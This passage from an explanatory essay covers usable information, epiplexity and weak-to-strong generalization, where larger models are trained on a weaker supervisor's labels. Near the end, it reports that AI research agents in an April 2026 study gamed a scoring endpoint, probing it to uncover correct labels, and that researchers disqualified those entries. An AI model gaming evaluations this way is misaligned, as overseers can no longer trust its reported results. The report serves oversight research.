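In the exclusive-or example, specifying the function takes at most 4 bits, because only 16 functions turn two bits into one. Ten of the 16 would help the logistic predictor as much as ab does, and the other six are the two constants, a, b and the opposites of a and b. Picking a function that works therefore takes only log₂(16/10) ≈ 0.68 bits. The same function works for every pair of tosses, so over 1,000 pairs it makes 1,000 bits usable. Nottingham is right that the function contains information, but in this example it contains far too little to account for the gain.

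Part of the objection fails for RSA. Only one message below 8051 encrypts to 7400, and anyone who arrives at 42 can confirm it by encrypting it again. Nottingham's point about recognising the real message among gibberish applies instead to many ciphers that are attacked by trying every key. It is still fair to ask how the person decrypting the message got the factors. The intended recipient chose them and so starts with secret knowledge, whereas an eavesdropper can start with none and compute them by factoring 8051.

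Nottingham's point matters most for functions that come from training on huge amounts of text. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) study such functions in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*. Probing means training a small predictor on a language model's internal representation of a sentence to see whether it encodes, for example, which words are verbs. By the data processing inequality, the representation can't contain more information about which words are verbs than the sentence does. Pimentel and Cotterell instead measure information for an agent that has seen a limited number of examples and predicts according to its beliefs, which they call Bayesian mutual information. Processing can raise this quantity. It can also be negative. With few examples of English grammatical relations, the agent predicted worse using the representations from several language models than it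 did with no input.

Their proof that processing can help is the counterexample in which Nottingham found a flaw. An agent sees a count y and must forecast whether X is 1. The true chance is 1/(1 + e^(−(y − m))), where m is the mean of the counts. The agent knows this formula but not m. Suppose it thinks m is equally likely to be 2 or 4, and sees y = 3. The chance is 73% if m is 2 and 27% if m is 4, so the agent forecasts 50%. If m is really 2 and the agent sees y − m instead, it sees 1 and forecasts 73%. Anyone who knows m can undo the subtraction, so the mutual information between the count and X stays the same.

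Nottingham's criticism is accurate. The theorem still holds, because it is only the claim that the inequality can fail for Bayesian information, and one example proves that. But the example doesn't show that the agent, which doesn't know m, could have made this improvement on its own. Pimentel and Cotterell also prove that, under certain conditions, Bayesian information approaches ordinary mutual information as the agent sees more examples. By then the agent has learned m from the data, so the subtraction no longer helps.

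*Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2025) studies a problem in which a useful processing function can be learned without labels. Two classes of data form clouds in a space with many dimensions, and a classifier estimates the centre of each cloud from a few labelled examples. If it knew the true centres, processing the data could not help. When it has to estimate them, discarding dimensions that don't separate the classes reduces its errors. With 10 labelled examples per class and centres four standard deviations apart, Turgeman and Tirer's formula gives an error rate of about 30% in 1,000 dimensions and about 10% after reduction to 100. The best possible rate is 2.3%. They prove that which dimensions to keep can be learned from enough unlabelled examples, so the function does come from extra data, as Nottingham says, but that data needs no labels.

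None of these results contradicts the data processing inequality, because that theorem concerns mutual information and V-information is a different quantity. The researchers disagree only about wording. Xu and colleagues write that V-information violates the inequality, and Frey and Ethayarajh also call it a violation. In *Data Checklist*, Zhang, Behzad and colleagues, including Ethayarajh, say that a helpful feature doesn't violate the inequality, because the feature only makes existing information more usable.

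*Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* (2026) includes a version of the inequality that holds for any way of scoring predictions, as long as the predictors are unrestricted. A predictor given the original input can process it first and then apply any rule that works on the processed input. The argument also works for a restricted family if adding the processing step to any member gives another member of the family. It fails for logistic predictors given a and b, because a predictor that multiplies a and b first is no longer logistic in a and b.

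Processing can therefore raise usable information only if it is beyond the observer's family V. But the observer may be able to do that processing at another time, when it can use more computation. Suppose V contains only calculations that take less than a second. A model that spends an hour factoring a long number and stores the result can use the factors from then on, even when it has only a second to answer.

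## What a bounded learner can extract from computed data

V-information takes the family of predictors, V, as given. It doesn't account for the work of finding a predictor or the memory needed to store it, so a short rule for multiplying and a memorised table of a billion products count the same if V contains both. It also measures only the uncertainty that remains, not how much a predictor had to learn to reduce it to that level. The January 2026 paper *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, by Finzi, Qiu, Jiang and colleagues, proposes a measure of what was learned.

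### Program length and leftover surprise

Imagine sending someone a large file in as few bits as possible. You could first send a program that gives a probability to every possible file, and then use those probabilities to encode the real one. A file with probability p takes about log₂(1/p) bits, so a program that predicts well makes the second part of the message short. But a program that predicts well may itself be long. The average length of the whole message is

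|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the length of the program in bits, P(X) is the probability it gives to the file, and E averages over the files that the source might produce.

Finzi and colleagues consider only programs that run within a time limit T, and choose the one that minimizes the program's length plus the average length of the data when encoded with it. The chosen program's length is the data's epiplexity (short for "epistemic complexity"), written S_T(X). The average length of the encoded data is the time-bounded entropy, H_T(X). Epiplexity measures the structure that an observer with this time limit can find in the data, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random to that observer.

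Suppose the file lists 100,000 pairs of fair coin tosses, each followed by its exclusive-or, for 300,000 bits in all. A program that treats every bit as a coin toss might be 50 bits long, and encoding the file with it would take another 300,000. A program that computes the third bit of each triple from the first two might be 200 bits long, but encoding the file would take only another 200,000. The second total is smaller, so the epiplexity is 200 bits and the time-bounded entropy is 200,000. If the file held a single triple, the longer program would save one bit of encoding but add 150 bits of program, so the 50-bit program would give the smaller total. Describing a pattern reduces the total only if the pattern recurs often enough to save more bits than the description adds, which is why epiplexity usually grows with the size of a dataset.

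A file of coin tosses has almost no epiplexity, because a very short program describes it as well as any other program does. A file that alternates 0 and 1 also has little epiplexity, and it has little time-bounded entropy.

The time limit matters most when a short program exists but takes too long to run. Kotha's blog post *From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)* gives the example of all the theorems that a proof checker accepts. A short program can describe them by listing every possible string and keeping the ones that pass. For a learner with unlimited time, that is the best description, so mathematics would have very little structure. A learner with limited time can't use that program and would probably do better with a longer one that stores the patterns mathematicians use repeatedly.

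### A short program that creates randomness

The output of a pseudorandom generator looks random to any fast test, but a short random string, called the seed, determines all of it. If the seed has k bits, the Shannon entropy of the output is therefore at most k, however long the output is. For an observer limited to polynomial time (a running time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length), Finzi and colleagues prove that stretching k bits to n gives

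H_poly(output) − H_poly(seed) > n − k − nε(k) − c.

Here ε(k) is the small advantage that a fast test might have in spotting the generator's output, and c is a constant. If a generator stretches 256 bits to a million and we ignore the small terms, the time-bounded entropy rises from 256 bits to about a million. The theorem assumes that such generators exist, which nobody has proved.

The proof turns a good predictor into a test. A fast model saves at least 10 bits on a string if it gives that string a probability at least 2¹⁰ times higher than coin tossing would. Probabilities add up to 1, so the model can save this much on at most one string in 1,024. Checking whether a string is one of these is a fast test, so the generator's output can't pass it noticeably more often than coin tosses do. The same argument works for any other number of bits. Adding up the possible savings gives an average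 of at most 2 + nε(k) bits, so the model still needs almost n bits on average to encode the output.

Nottingham objects that in such examples new information enters through the choice of processing function. Here, the length of the generator's code limits how much can enter that way. If the code is 10,000 bits long, choosing it supplies at most about 10,000 bits. But time-bounded entropy can increase by a million bits, or by a billion with a longer output, while the code stays essentially the same. The observer can even have a copy of the code, because only the seed has to stay secret.

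The objection holds when a short, fast program can undo the processing. In that case, the total of epiplexity and time-bounded entropy can rise by at most about the length of that program, for an observer with enough extra time to run it. Writing a file backwards, for example, creates almost nothing new. Finzi and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants to create information by computation should avoid functions that are easy to reverse.

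But the generator creates only randomness. Treating the output as n coin tosses shows that its epiplexity and time-bounded entropy sum to at most n + c. The entropy accounts for nearly all of that, so the epiplexity is at most about c + nε(k). A learner could train on the million bits and learn almost nothing. The output also has no more mutual information with the outside world than the seed did. The theorem refutes the claim that a processing function must contain all the information that appears to come out of it, but it does not show that a learner can gain knowledge from such output.

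### Three rules of equal length

Finzi and colleagues turned to elementary cellular automata for evidence about structure. Such an automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all change at once. A cell's next state depends on its current state and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of states, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules, and specifying one takes 8 bits.

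They trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict from a row of 64 cells what the row would be 48 steps later. They did this for three rules, with networks of many sizes, and estimated both quantities for final rows totaling 100 million cells.

| Rule | A cell's next state | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The opposite of its left neighbour's state | Low | Low |
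| 30 | Its left neighbour's state, reversed if the cell itself or its right neighbour is 1 | Highest | Almost none |
| 54 | Its own state, reversed if at least one neighbour is 1 | Medium | High |

Rule 15 is easy because 48 reversals cancel out, leaving the original pattern shifted 48 places to the right, and the networks learned this quickly. They made no progress with rule 30, whose final rows were as unpredictable to them as coin tosses. With rule 54, they kept improving slowly as they got more computation.

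The rules are equally long and ran for the same number of steps, so neither program length nor the amount of computation explains why only rule 54 gave the networks much to learn. Rule 54 produces small patterns that travel along the row and collide in regular ways. A network without enough compute to simulate all 48 steps can still learn which patterns exist, how fast they move and what happens when they meet. All of this follows from the 8 bits that specify the rule, though it doesn't appear in them.

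A further experiment tested this explanation by training networks to predict rule 54 after 64 steps. Some networks predicted the final row directly, while others wrote out an intermediate row every four steps. At low computing budgets, predicting directly gave the shorter two-part code, and epiplexity at first rose with the budget. Past a certain budget, the step-by-step networks suddenly did better and epiplexity fell sharply. Finzi and colleagues think these networks had learned the short rule and had enough computation to apply it repeatedly. A learner with less computation needed a longer program because it could not run the short one.

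*Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies epiplexity to simulated markets, notes that the epiplexity of simulated data can collapse if the learner gets the simulator's code. Having the code helps only if the learner has time to run it.

### Inferring what the generating program already had

The automaton networks had to find shortcuts for a calculation that the generating program carried out in full. Two other experiments gave networks a task that the generating program never had to perform.

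In one experiment, the program took a random row of 32 cells and applied rule 30 for four steps, which is few enough for a network to learn. But it deleted the first h cells of the starting row, with h between 0 and 5, before showing that row to the network. The network then predicted the final row one cell at a time. Each cell it saw gave it some evidence about the missing ones, which it could use to predict the next cell.

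The networks reached a loss of h bits per row, the lowest possible, since the h missing cells were random. The computation needed to reach this loss grew exponentially with h, as would be expected if a network tries all 2ʰ possible starts (32 when h is 5) and drops each one when it conflicts with a cell of the final row. Epiplexity also grew as more cells were missing. The generating program never had to work out the missing cells, because it already had them.

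The other experiment used Markov chains, sequences in which the probabilities for each symbol depend only on the symbol before it. For each example, the program generated a random table of these probabilities for eight symbols and used it to produce a sequence of 512 symbols. The network received the sequence and the table with the probabilities for h of the eight symbols removed.

Suppose the network has just seen a B. If the table includes the probabilities for B, the network can look them up, as the generating program always does. If not, it can count what followed B earlier in the sequence. If A followed six times out of eight, A is a good guess.

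Whenever part of the table was missing, the networks reached the loss expected from looking up the entries that were present and counting for the rest. They learned to look up entries before they learned to count. Epiplexity was higher when they needed both methods than when the whole table was present or missing.

The Markov chain networks matched the true probabilities of their data by learning a method of inference that the generating program did not contain. This bears on a common argument that a model trained on human text can at best match the people who wrote it. Training rewards the model for giving the text a high probability, and on average nothing does that better than the true probabilities of the process that produced the text. A perfect model would therefore match those probabilities, but it could do so without copying how the writers worked. Finzi and colleagues cite an example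 from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. A model that can predict the murderer's name just before a mystery novel reveals it must have worked out who did it, even though the novelist may have picked the murderer first and then planted the clues.

The argument therefore does not hold in general. A model can become better than its authors at working backwards from evidence to causes, provided the text contains the evidence. This does not mean the model will correct mistakes that all the authors share. The model's own writing will not show the extra ability either. If you use one of the Markov chain networks to continue a sequence, it will produce a sequence like any other. To benefit from what it learned, you need to give it a sequence with an unknown cause and use its predictions to identify the cause.

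### How much structure the theory guarantees

The theory establishes much less about structure than about randomness. Finzi and colleagues prove that, if one-way functions exist, there are sources of n-bit data whose epiplexity grows at least in proportion to log n. For a million bits, log₂ n is about 20. They call this a very modest amount, far below what they estimate for natural data. The proof also doesn't identify a specific source with this property.

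This theorem also does not show that computation creates structure. The program that generates the data in the proof contains a secret key about a fifth as long as the data. By the theorem, a good model of the data must contain at least roughly log n bits, which is far less than the generating program already contains.

A stronger result would be that the epiplexity of a program's output can exceed the program's length by any amount. Finzi and colleagues think this is likely but have not proved it. Their evidence comes from the experiments with automata and with missing cells and probabilities. So Nottingham's objection has been proved wrong for randomness, but the evidence against it for structure is only experimental. The objection remains strong for functions learned from huge amounts of text, since those can be very long.

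### Reading structure from a loss curve

Nobody can search through every program to find the best one, so researchers estimate epiplexity with neural networks. The space needed to store all of a network's parameters would greatly overstate how much it has learned, since even an untrained network has millions of them. A better measure is the length of a description of how to reproduce the training.

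Suppose a sender and a receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes the first piece of training data using the network's current predictions. The receiver decodes it, and both train on it, so their networks stay identical. They repeat this to the end of the data. The receiver now has both the data and the trained network. To find the network's share of the cost, subtract what it would have cost to encode the same data with the finished network:

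epiplexity ≈ Σ (loss when the network first saw the data − loss of the finished network on the same data).

On a graph of loss during training, this is the area between the curve and its final level. For example, suppose the loss falls in a straight line from 5 bits per token to 3 over the first million tokens (the word fragments or other units a network reads) and then stays flat. The area is ½ × 2 × 1,000,000, or a million bits. The area is zero for random data, because the loss stays flat throughout, and small for very simple data, because the loss drops suddenly.

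This estimate, called prequential, is easy to compute from any training run whose loss was recorded. But it is not rigorous, because subtracting one estimate from another doesn't give a guaranteed upper bound, and the short program whose existence it suggests might not run within the time allowed.

In requential coding, a student network instead trains on data that a teacher network generates. Because any typical sample from the teacher will do, the sender needs only enough bits at each step to cover the difference between the teacher's and the student's predictions. This method gives an actual program with a known running time, but takes two to ten times as long to compute.

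Finzi and colleagues found that the prequential estimate was usually several times larger, but the two estimates mostly ranked datasets alike. A later paper, *Requential Coding* (2026), criticizes the loss-curve method much more strongly. It reports that randomness in the data inflates the prequential code, so random strings, images and text all get similar scores. Under requential coding, random and repetitive strings scored lowest and text scored highest.

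Finzi and colleagues used requential coding to compare 5 billion tokens each of web text, chess games and small greyscale images. The text had the most epiplexity and the images the least. The images had the most information in total, but more than 99% of it was random detail, such as the exact brightness of each pixel. They suggest that the difference in epiplexity is why training on text helps with so many other tasks and training on images does not.

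### Whether more structure makes a more capable model

Epiplexity measures how much structure a learner extracts, whether or not that structure is useful or even true. For example, a supervisor might multiply correctly except for always giving 7 × 8 as 54. The best program for a long list of this supervisor's products needs an extra instruction for the exception, so the list has slightly more epiplexity than a correct one would.

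Even so, data with more structure might tend to be better for training. As one example, Finzi and colleagues trained networks on records of chess games in two formats, with the final position either after the moves or before them. Working out the position from the moves is mechanical, but guessing the moves from the position takes more understanding of chess. The position-first format had higher epiplexity and higher loss. After some further training, networks that started with this format solved chess puzzles about as well as the others and were clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

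Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on language models in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They trained a separate model on each of five kinds of text, including research papers, computer code and Wikipedia. Models whose text had higher epiplexity did better on average at seven other tasks. The correlation was strong (0.88), but it rests on five models and on the loss-curve estimate of epiplexity.

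They also built a method that chooses training text by its expected gain in epiplexity. A model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on this text averaged 43.3% on ten tasks, compared with 42.8% for the best earlier selection method and 42.2% with no selection. With 124 million parameters, the new method and the earlier one were practically tied.

Su and colleagues had one copy of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, write training text for another, and rewarded the writer for raising the learner's epiplexity. After further training on seven language tasks, the learner averaged 76.7 points, compared with 73.9 for a copy that had not trained on the synthetic text. Text from an unrewarded writer raised the score to 76.0, so most of the gain came from training on GPT-2's own output rather than from the reward. There was no gain when writer and learner both started with random parameters, which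 means the benefit of the synthetic text depended on what GPT-2 had already learned from human writing.

In an independent test, *PRECOCIAL* (Gu, Payani and Ellis, 2026) trained very small networks on data with no human writing in it before training them on Wikipedia articles. The data consisted of abstract symbols produced by short programs, in patterns such as nested brackets, sorted lists and cellular automata. Training first on the output of a hand-written program made the networks slightly better at predicting Wikipedia. The improvement was larger with programs that a language model had revised over ten rounds, keeping only the changes that helped.

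Across 26 such programs, higher epiplexity was associated with better prediction of Wikipedia later (a rank correlation of −0.64 with perplexity, a measure of prediction error). The final loss on the symbols did not predict Wikipedia performance. Epiplexity was better at separating broad types of program than at ranking similar ones. In two of three searches, the program from the halfway point had higher epiplexity than the final program, even though the final programs gave better results overall.

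In artificial data, more structure can also go with worse results. *A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance* (Hongmin Li, 2026) compares two sets of artificial sequences. The first had rich background patterns but rarely contained the clue that mattered for a later task, while the second had simpler patterns and nearly always contained the clue. The first set scored higher on a measure meant to capture total structure in all three runs, but in two of them the second set led to higher accuracy once the background changed. The measure was based on how low the loss got, not on epiplexity, so the result doesn't test epiplexity directly. It does illustrate, as Finzi and colleagues concede, that a network can learn a great deal that is irrelevant to a given task.

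Other researchers want to use epiplexity during training. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) tracks it in models that generate their own training problems, and *Compositional Objectives* (2026) proposes a faster substitute because the existing estimates are too slow to guide each training step. Both will need to show that the structure they increase is useful.

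### Information or computation

Explaining this may not require a new kind of information. Gwern gives the example of a language model that learns chess from Stockfish's games, and says the model receives "not information, but computation". On this view, the data processing inequality is correct but irrelevant. Finzi and colleagues prefer to say that computation creates information.

Part of this disagreement is about words, since both sides would make the same prediction about a model trained on those games.

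Cellular automaton rules 30 and 54 take the same amount of computation to run, but networks learned nothing useful from rule 30's data and kept learning from rule 54's. The amount of computation used to produce a dataset is therefore not enough to predict how useful it will be for training. Epiplexity distinguishes the two datasets, but only after someone has trained networks on them, so it describes the difference without explaining why rule 54 produces learnable patterns and rule 30 does not.

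The theorem about pseudorandom generators supports Gwern's side, but it depends on the cryptographic assumption that one-way functions exist. If they did not, a fast observer could distinguish every generator's output from random bits, and the increase in time-bounded entropy would disappear. Whether one-way functions exist is a question about computation that Shannon's theorems cannot settle.

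## Training on labels and critiques from a weaker supervisor

Nobody can yet test a training method by having people supervise a model far more capable than themselves. In 2023, Burns and colleagues proposed a stand-in for that test, with a small language model as the supervisor. They trained the small model on correct answers to a task and had it label new questions. Then they trained a larger model, the student, on those labels, mistakes included. They also trained a copy of the larger model on the correct answers, to find roughly the best that the student could do. This is the ceiling. Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when the student does better than its supervisor, and they measured it by

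share of gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, the share is 0.5.

The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much pretraining computation as the smallest. On 22 language tasks, such as judging whether one sentence implies another, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the weakest supervisors but could recover more than 40% when the two models were close in size. Students did worst at predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people preferred, which is the kind of prediction developers use to train chatbots. There they usually recovered about 10%.

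Burns and colleagues got much better results on the language tasks by also rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, even when those answers contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median share of the performance gap recovered rose from about 25% to nearly 80%.

### Picking out a rule with unreliable labels

Counting bits shows how a student can learn the right answers from wrong labels. Suppose a supervisor answers yes-or-no questions and gets each one wrong with probability 0.3, at random. If yes and no are equally common, a label carries

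1 + 0.7 log₂ 0.7 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3 ≈ 0.119 bits

about the right answer. Suppose also that earlier training left the student with 2²⁰ possible rules for answering such questions (about a million), one of which is always right. Picking one rule out of 2²⁰ takes 20 bits, so the student needs at least 20/0.119, or about 170 labels.

A simple method needs a few hundred more. The student counts how many labels each rule agrees with. The right rule agrees with about 70% of them. Suppose each wrong rule differs from the right one on a random half of the questions, and so agrees with about 50% of the labels. The chance that a particular wrong rule does at least as well as the right one on n labels is then at most

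(0.5 + √(0.7 × 0.3))ⁿ ≈ 0.958ⁿ.

With 434 labels, there is less than a 1% chance that any of a million wrong rules fits the labels as well as the correct rule does. If none does, the student learns the correct rule and makes no errors on new questions, while the supervisor still gets 30% of them wrong. This is consistent with the data processing inequality, because the 434 labels can together carry about 51 bits, and picking one rule out of a million takes only about 20.

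The student needs the labels only to choose among rules. If the right rule takes a million bits to write down, the labels need to provide only 20 of them, and earlier training provides the rest. A student that had to learn the whole rule from this supervisor would need at least 8.4 million labels.

### Errors that the student can learn

Now suppose the supervisor is still wrong 30% of the time, but always on the same kind of question, say those longer than 100 words. The student's list might include the rule "give the right answer to short questions and the wrong answer to long ones". That rule agrees with every label, while the right rule agrees with only 70% of them. A student that tries to match its labels will choose the wrong rule, and more labels will strengthen that choice. It will also need fewer labels than if the errors were random, because labels without noise can each carry a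 full bit about the rule the supervisor follows. As few as 20 could be enough.

Burns and colleagues tested both kinds of error with simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. In one test, the supervisor saw only some of the features that the student saw, so the student could reproduce the supervisor's answers exactly, and it barely improved on them. When they instead trained the student on correct labels, with enough flipped at random to match the supervisor's accuracy, the student did much better than its labels. They also combined the two by adding random noise to the labels of a supervisor that the student could reproduce. The student ended up about as accurate as that supervisor had been before they added the noise, because it removed the random errors but kept the systematic ones.

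In a more extreme test, they added a sentence with the supervisor's opinion to every prompt, which made copying trivial. The average share of the gap recovered fell from around 0.2 to 0.002, or from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the reward for confidence.

The mistakes of a real small model fall in between. Larger students copied fewer of them than smaller students, despite having more capacity to copy them. This is encouraging, but it may not carry over to human supervisors. A large language model has been trained on a great deal of human writing and has probably learned to predict human mistakes much better than those of a small model.

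Students also tended to learn the right answers first and the supervisor's errors later. On the language tasks, stopping training at the best point would have raised the share recovered by about 15 percentage points. But finding that point requires correct answers, which this kind of supervisor doesn't have.

### How much a disagreement is worth

A student can improve on its supervisor only by disagreeing with it. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a theorem about how much the disagreement is worth. They call the average squared difference between the student's answers and the supervisor's the misfit. Under certain assumptions,

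student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit,

where both errors are average squared differences from the truth.

For example, suppose a supervisor weighs a parcel at home and again at the office, and reads 9 kg and 13 kg. The student knows from earlier training that moving a parcel doesn't change its weight, so it has to give one number for both places. The number that best fits the two labels is 11. If the parcel really weighs 10 kg, then

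- the supervisor's error is (1² + 3²)/2 = 5
- the misfit is (2² + 2²)/2 = 4
- the student's error is 1² = 1, which is 5 − 4.

The student removes the part of the supervisor's error that conflicts with its own knowledge. The supervisor's readings are also 1 kg too high on average, and the student keeps that error because nothing in its knowledge rules it out.

The proof treats each full set of answers as a point, with the squared distance between two points defined as the average squared difference between their answers. Training moves the student to the point nearest the supervisor among those it can reach. The theorem assumes that the truth is also within reach, and that the reachable points form a convex set, meaning that the student can produce any blend of two sets of answers it can produce. The supervisor, the student and the truth form a triangle. If the angle at the student were less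 than 90 degrees, a small step towards the truth would bring the student closer to the supervisor. Convexity guarantees that the student could take that step, so it would not have been at the nearest point. The angle is therefore at least 90 degrees, and by Pythagoras's theorem the squared distance from supervisor to truth is at least the squared distance from supervisor to student plus the squared distance from student to truth.

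The student's improvement on its supervisor depends on the truth being among the answers the student can give. Suppose someone put another 4 kg in the parcel on the way to the office, so that the true weights are 10 and 14. The labels are still 9 and 13, the student still answers 11, and the misfit is still 4. But now the supervisor's error is 1 and the student's is (1² + 3²)/2 = 5. The student's firm belief has made it less accurate than its supervisor, and the labels can't be used to tell this case from the earlier one.

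Charikar and colleagues also prove a version for a student that can only approximate the truth and sees a limited number of labels. This version adds terms for both limitations. The terms for limited data shrink with the fourth root of the number of labels, so halving them takes 16 times as many labels. In their experiments on synthetic and real data, the gain closely matched the misfit.

Squared error suits numerical answers better than the probabilities that language models produce. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the theorem to Bregman divergences, a family of measures that includes squared error and the usual measure of difference between two probability forecasts. The main result still requires the set of possible student models to be convex, which isn't true of most neural networks. The paper therefore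 also studies students that blend the outputs of k models, for which the theorem holds with an extra error that vanishes as k grows.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) dropped both the convexity assumption and the assumption that the student can reach the truth. Averaged over many training runs, in which chance produces somewhat different supervisors and students, the gain is at least the misfit minus a leftover term. For squared error, this term grows with the student's own error and with the distance between the student's answers and the average answers of all the supervisors that could have produced that student. A student that matches this average gains the full misfit, because it leaves out the quirks of its particular supervisor. They prove that a large enough student does this in one example based on a form of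 linear regression.

This kind of averaging can't correct mistakes that every possible supervisor would make. If the supervisor's answers never vary, averaging leaves them unchanged. The leftover term is then zero only if the student either copies its supervisor exactly, and so gains nothing, or is already perfect.

### Fitting the supervisor too well

The misfit that produces the gain is also what training tries to reduce. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that for models that choose between categories,

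|student's error − supervisor's error| ≤ C √disagreement,

where C is a constant and the disagreement is the quantity that training minimizes. As it approaches zero, so does any difference in accuracy. Yao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence*, show that the same is true for a broad family of other training objectives. With unlimited data and a perfect fit to the labels, the student performs only as well as its supervisor.

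This is consistent with the bit count, in which more labels made the student more certain of the right rule. The two cases differ in whether the student can fit the labels perfectly. In these theorems the supervisor is a fixed function that always gives the same answer to the same question, so a flexible enough student can learn all of its mistakes. People make repeatable mistakes like these, but they also make random ones, which the student can't learn to predict, so its disagreement with the supervisor stays above zero however many labels there are.

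A student that closely imitates an overconfident supervisor also picks up its misplaced confidence, so the student's confidence isn't a much better guide to which answers to trust. A well-calibrated model is right, for example, on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. Yao, Yang and colleagues prove that on yes-or-no questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy can differ between student and supervisor by at most √(1 − e^(−d)), where d is the disagreement in natural-log units. If d is 0.01, that is about 10 percentage points.

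### What the supervisor teaches and what the student already has

In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Moniri and Hassani (2025) use simple mathematical models to work out which skills come from the student and which from the supervisor.

In one of their models, the student has no knowledge that the supervisor lacks. Both use ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum to data and penalizes large weights to avoid fitting random noise too closely. If the supervisor's penalty was too small, its answers contain some of that noise, and a student with a suitable penalty can remove part of it. If the supervisor's penalty was at or above the best value, the student can never do better than the supervisor.

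A student can outperform even a perfectly tuned supervisor if it penalizes the right weights. For example, if only ten of a thousand measurements matter for a task, a student with some prior information about which ten can heavily penalize the weights on the others, so the supervisor's errors in those weights do less harm. Moniri and Hassani suggest that such a preference could come from pretraining or a better-suited design.

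The last model is the closest to a pretrained language model. The task has an easy part that is specific to it and a hard part that many tasks share. The supervisor can learn only the easy part. The student already learned the hard part in pretraining and learns the easy part from the supervisor's labels. For example, a clerk could teach a model trained on law books how one office sorts its contracts, even if the clerk can't follow the harder clauses.

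In this picture, the gain depends on the student and supervisor knowing different things. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that such complementary knowledge was important to the gains in language models. The student's own knowledge helps only where the student doesn't make the same mistakes as the supervisor, as with the newspaper report of the coin toss.

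Weak labels can also make the student's existing knowledge easier to use. Burns and colleagues trained a linear classifier on correct labels to read answers from a large model's internal activity, and it was right 72% of the time. After they trained the large model on a weak supervisor's labels, a new linear classifier, also trained on correct labels, was right 78% of the time. Training the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. Training on flawed labels had therefore increased the usable information about the correct answers that a linear classifier could extract.

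### AI agents that search for better methods

In April 2026, Anthropic published results from AI agents that looked for better ways to train on weak labels. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, used a supervisor with half a billion parameters and a student with 4 billion, both from Alibaba's Qwen family. The main task was to predict which of two chat answers people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, for about $18,000, and recovered 97%.

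Most of the agents' methods used the student's own knowledge to decide which labels to believe. One, which recovered 78% of the gap, asked the untrained student for its opinion of each pair of answers and estimated how reliable the supervisor was on pairs of that kind. It then combined the two by Bayes's rule. Suppose the student gives answer A a 90% chance of being the preferred one, and a supervisor that is right 70% of the time picks B. The probability of A is then

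(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) ≈ 0.79,

so the method trains the student mostly towards A, against the label. Another method used epiplexity. It measured how far the student's loss on each example fell during training, and treated labels with little improvement as probable noise. It recovered 62%.

The best method scored 93% or more partly because the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and get back a score based on the correct labels. Some agents learned the correct label for a question by changing their answer to it and seeing whether the score went up. Others tried many random starting points and kept the one that scored highest. On programming questions, agents ignored the supervisor and ran the code to see whether it worked. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the researchers detected and disqualified entries of this kind. Even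 honest use of the scores lets information about the correct answers influence the choice of method.

Trying the methods on other tasks is a better test. The best method recovered 94% of the gap on judging mathematical solutions and 47% on judging code, though the researchers allowed some retuning of its settings. The second-best recovered 75% on mathematics but made the student worse on code. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's training system, accuracy rose by half a point, which could easily be chance. They found that the model's initial preferences between answers were too weak to correct the labels, and suspect that they had asked for those preferences poorly.

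With these two small models, a student trained only on weak labels could recover nearly all of the missing performance, so the poor 2023 results on human preferences were not a fixed limit. But the researchers needed correct answers to find the method and to measure how well it worked.

### Critiques from a weaker model

A written critique can carry far more information than a yes-or-no label, which carries at most 1 bit. The critique's author may not need to know the answer. For example, a reader who can't do the mathematics can still point out that a proof omits the case n = 0, and a stronger model can then add it.

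*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* tested this by having a strong model answer a question, a weak model criticize the answer, and the strong model revise it. On 60 problems from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, the strong model alone was right 71.7% of the time and the critic alone 40%. With the critiques, the strong model solved two more problems, raising its score to 75%. The gain was about 1.5 percentage points on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 10.5 points on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions.

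Much of the gain on IFEval may have come simply from making a second attempt. The researchers gave the strong model 16 attempts at each question and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. The model solved 77.8% with no critique and 90.8% with one. When they reused a single critique for all the attempts at a question, choosing where possible one that had turned a right answer into a wrong one, the model still solved 88.0%. They did not test a model that revised its answers with no critique at all. On the science questions, the critiques' content clearly mattered, because the model solved 83.8% with no critique, 90.4% with one, and only 83.3% with the harmful critiques.

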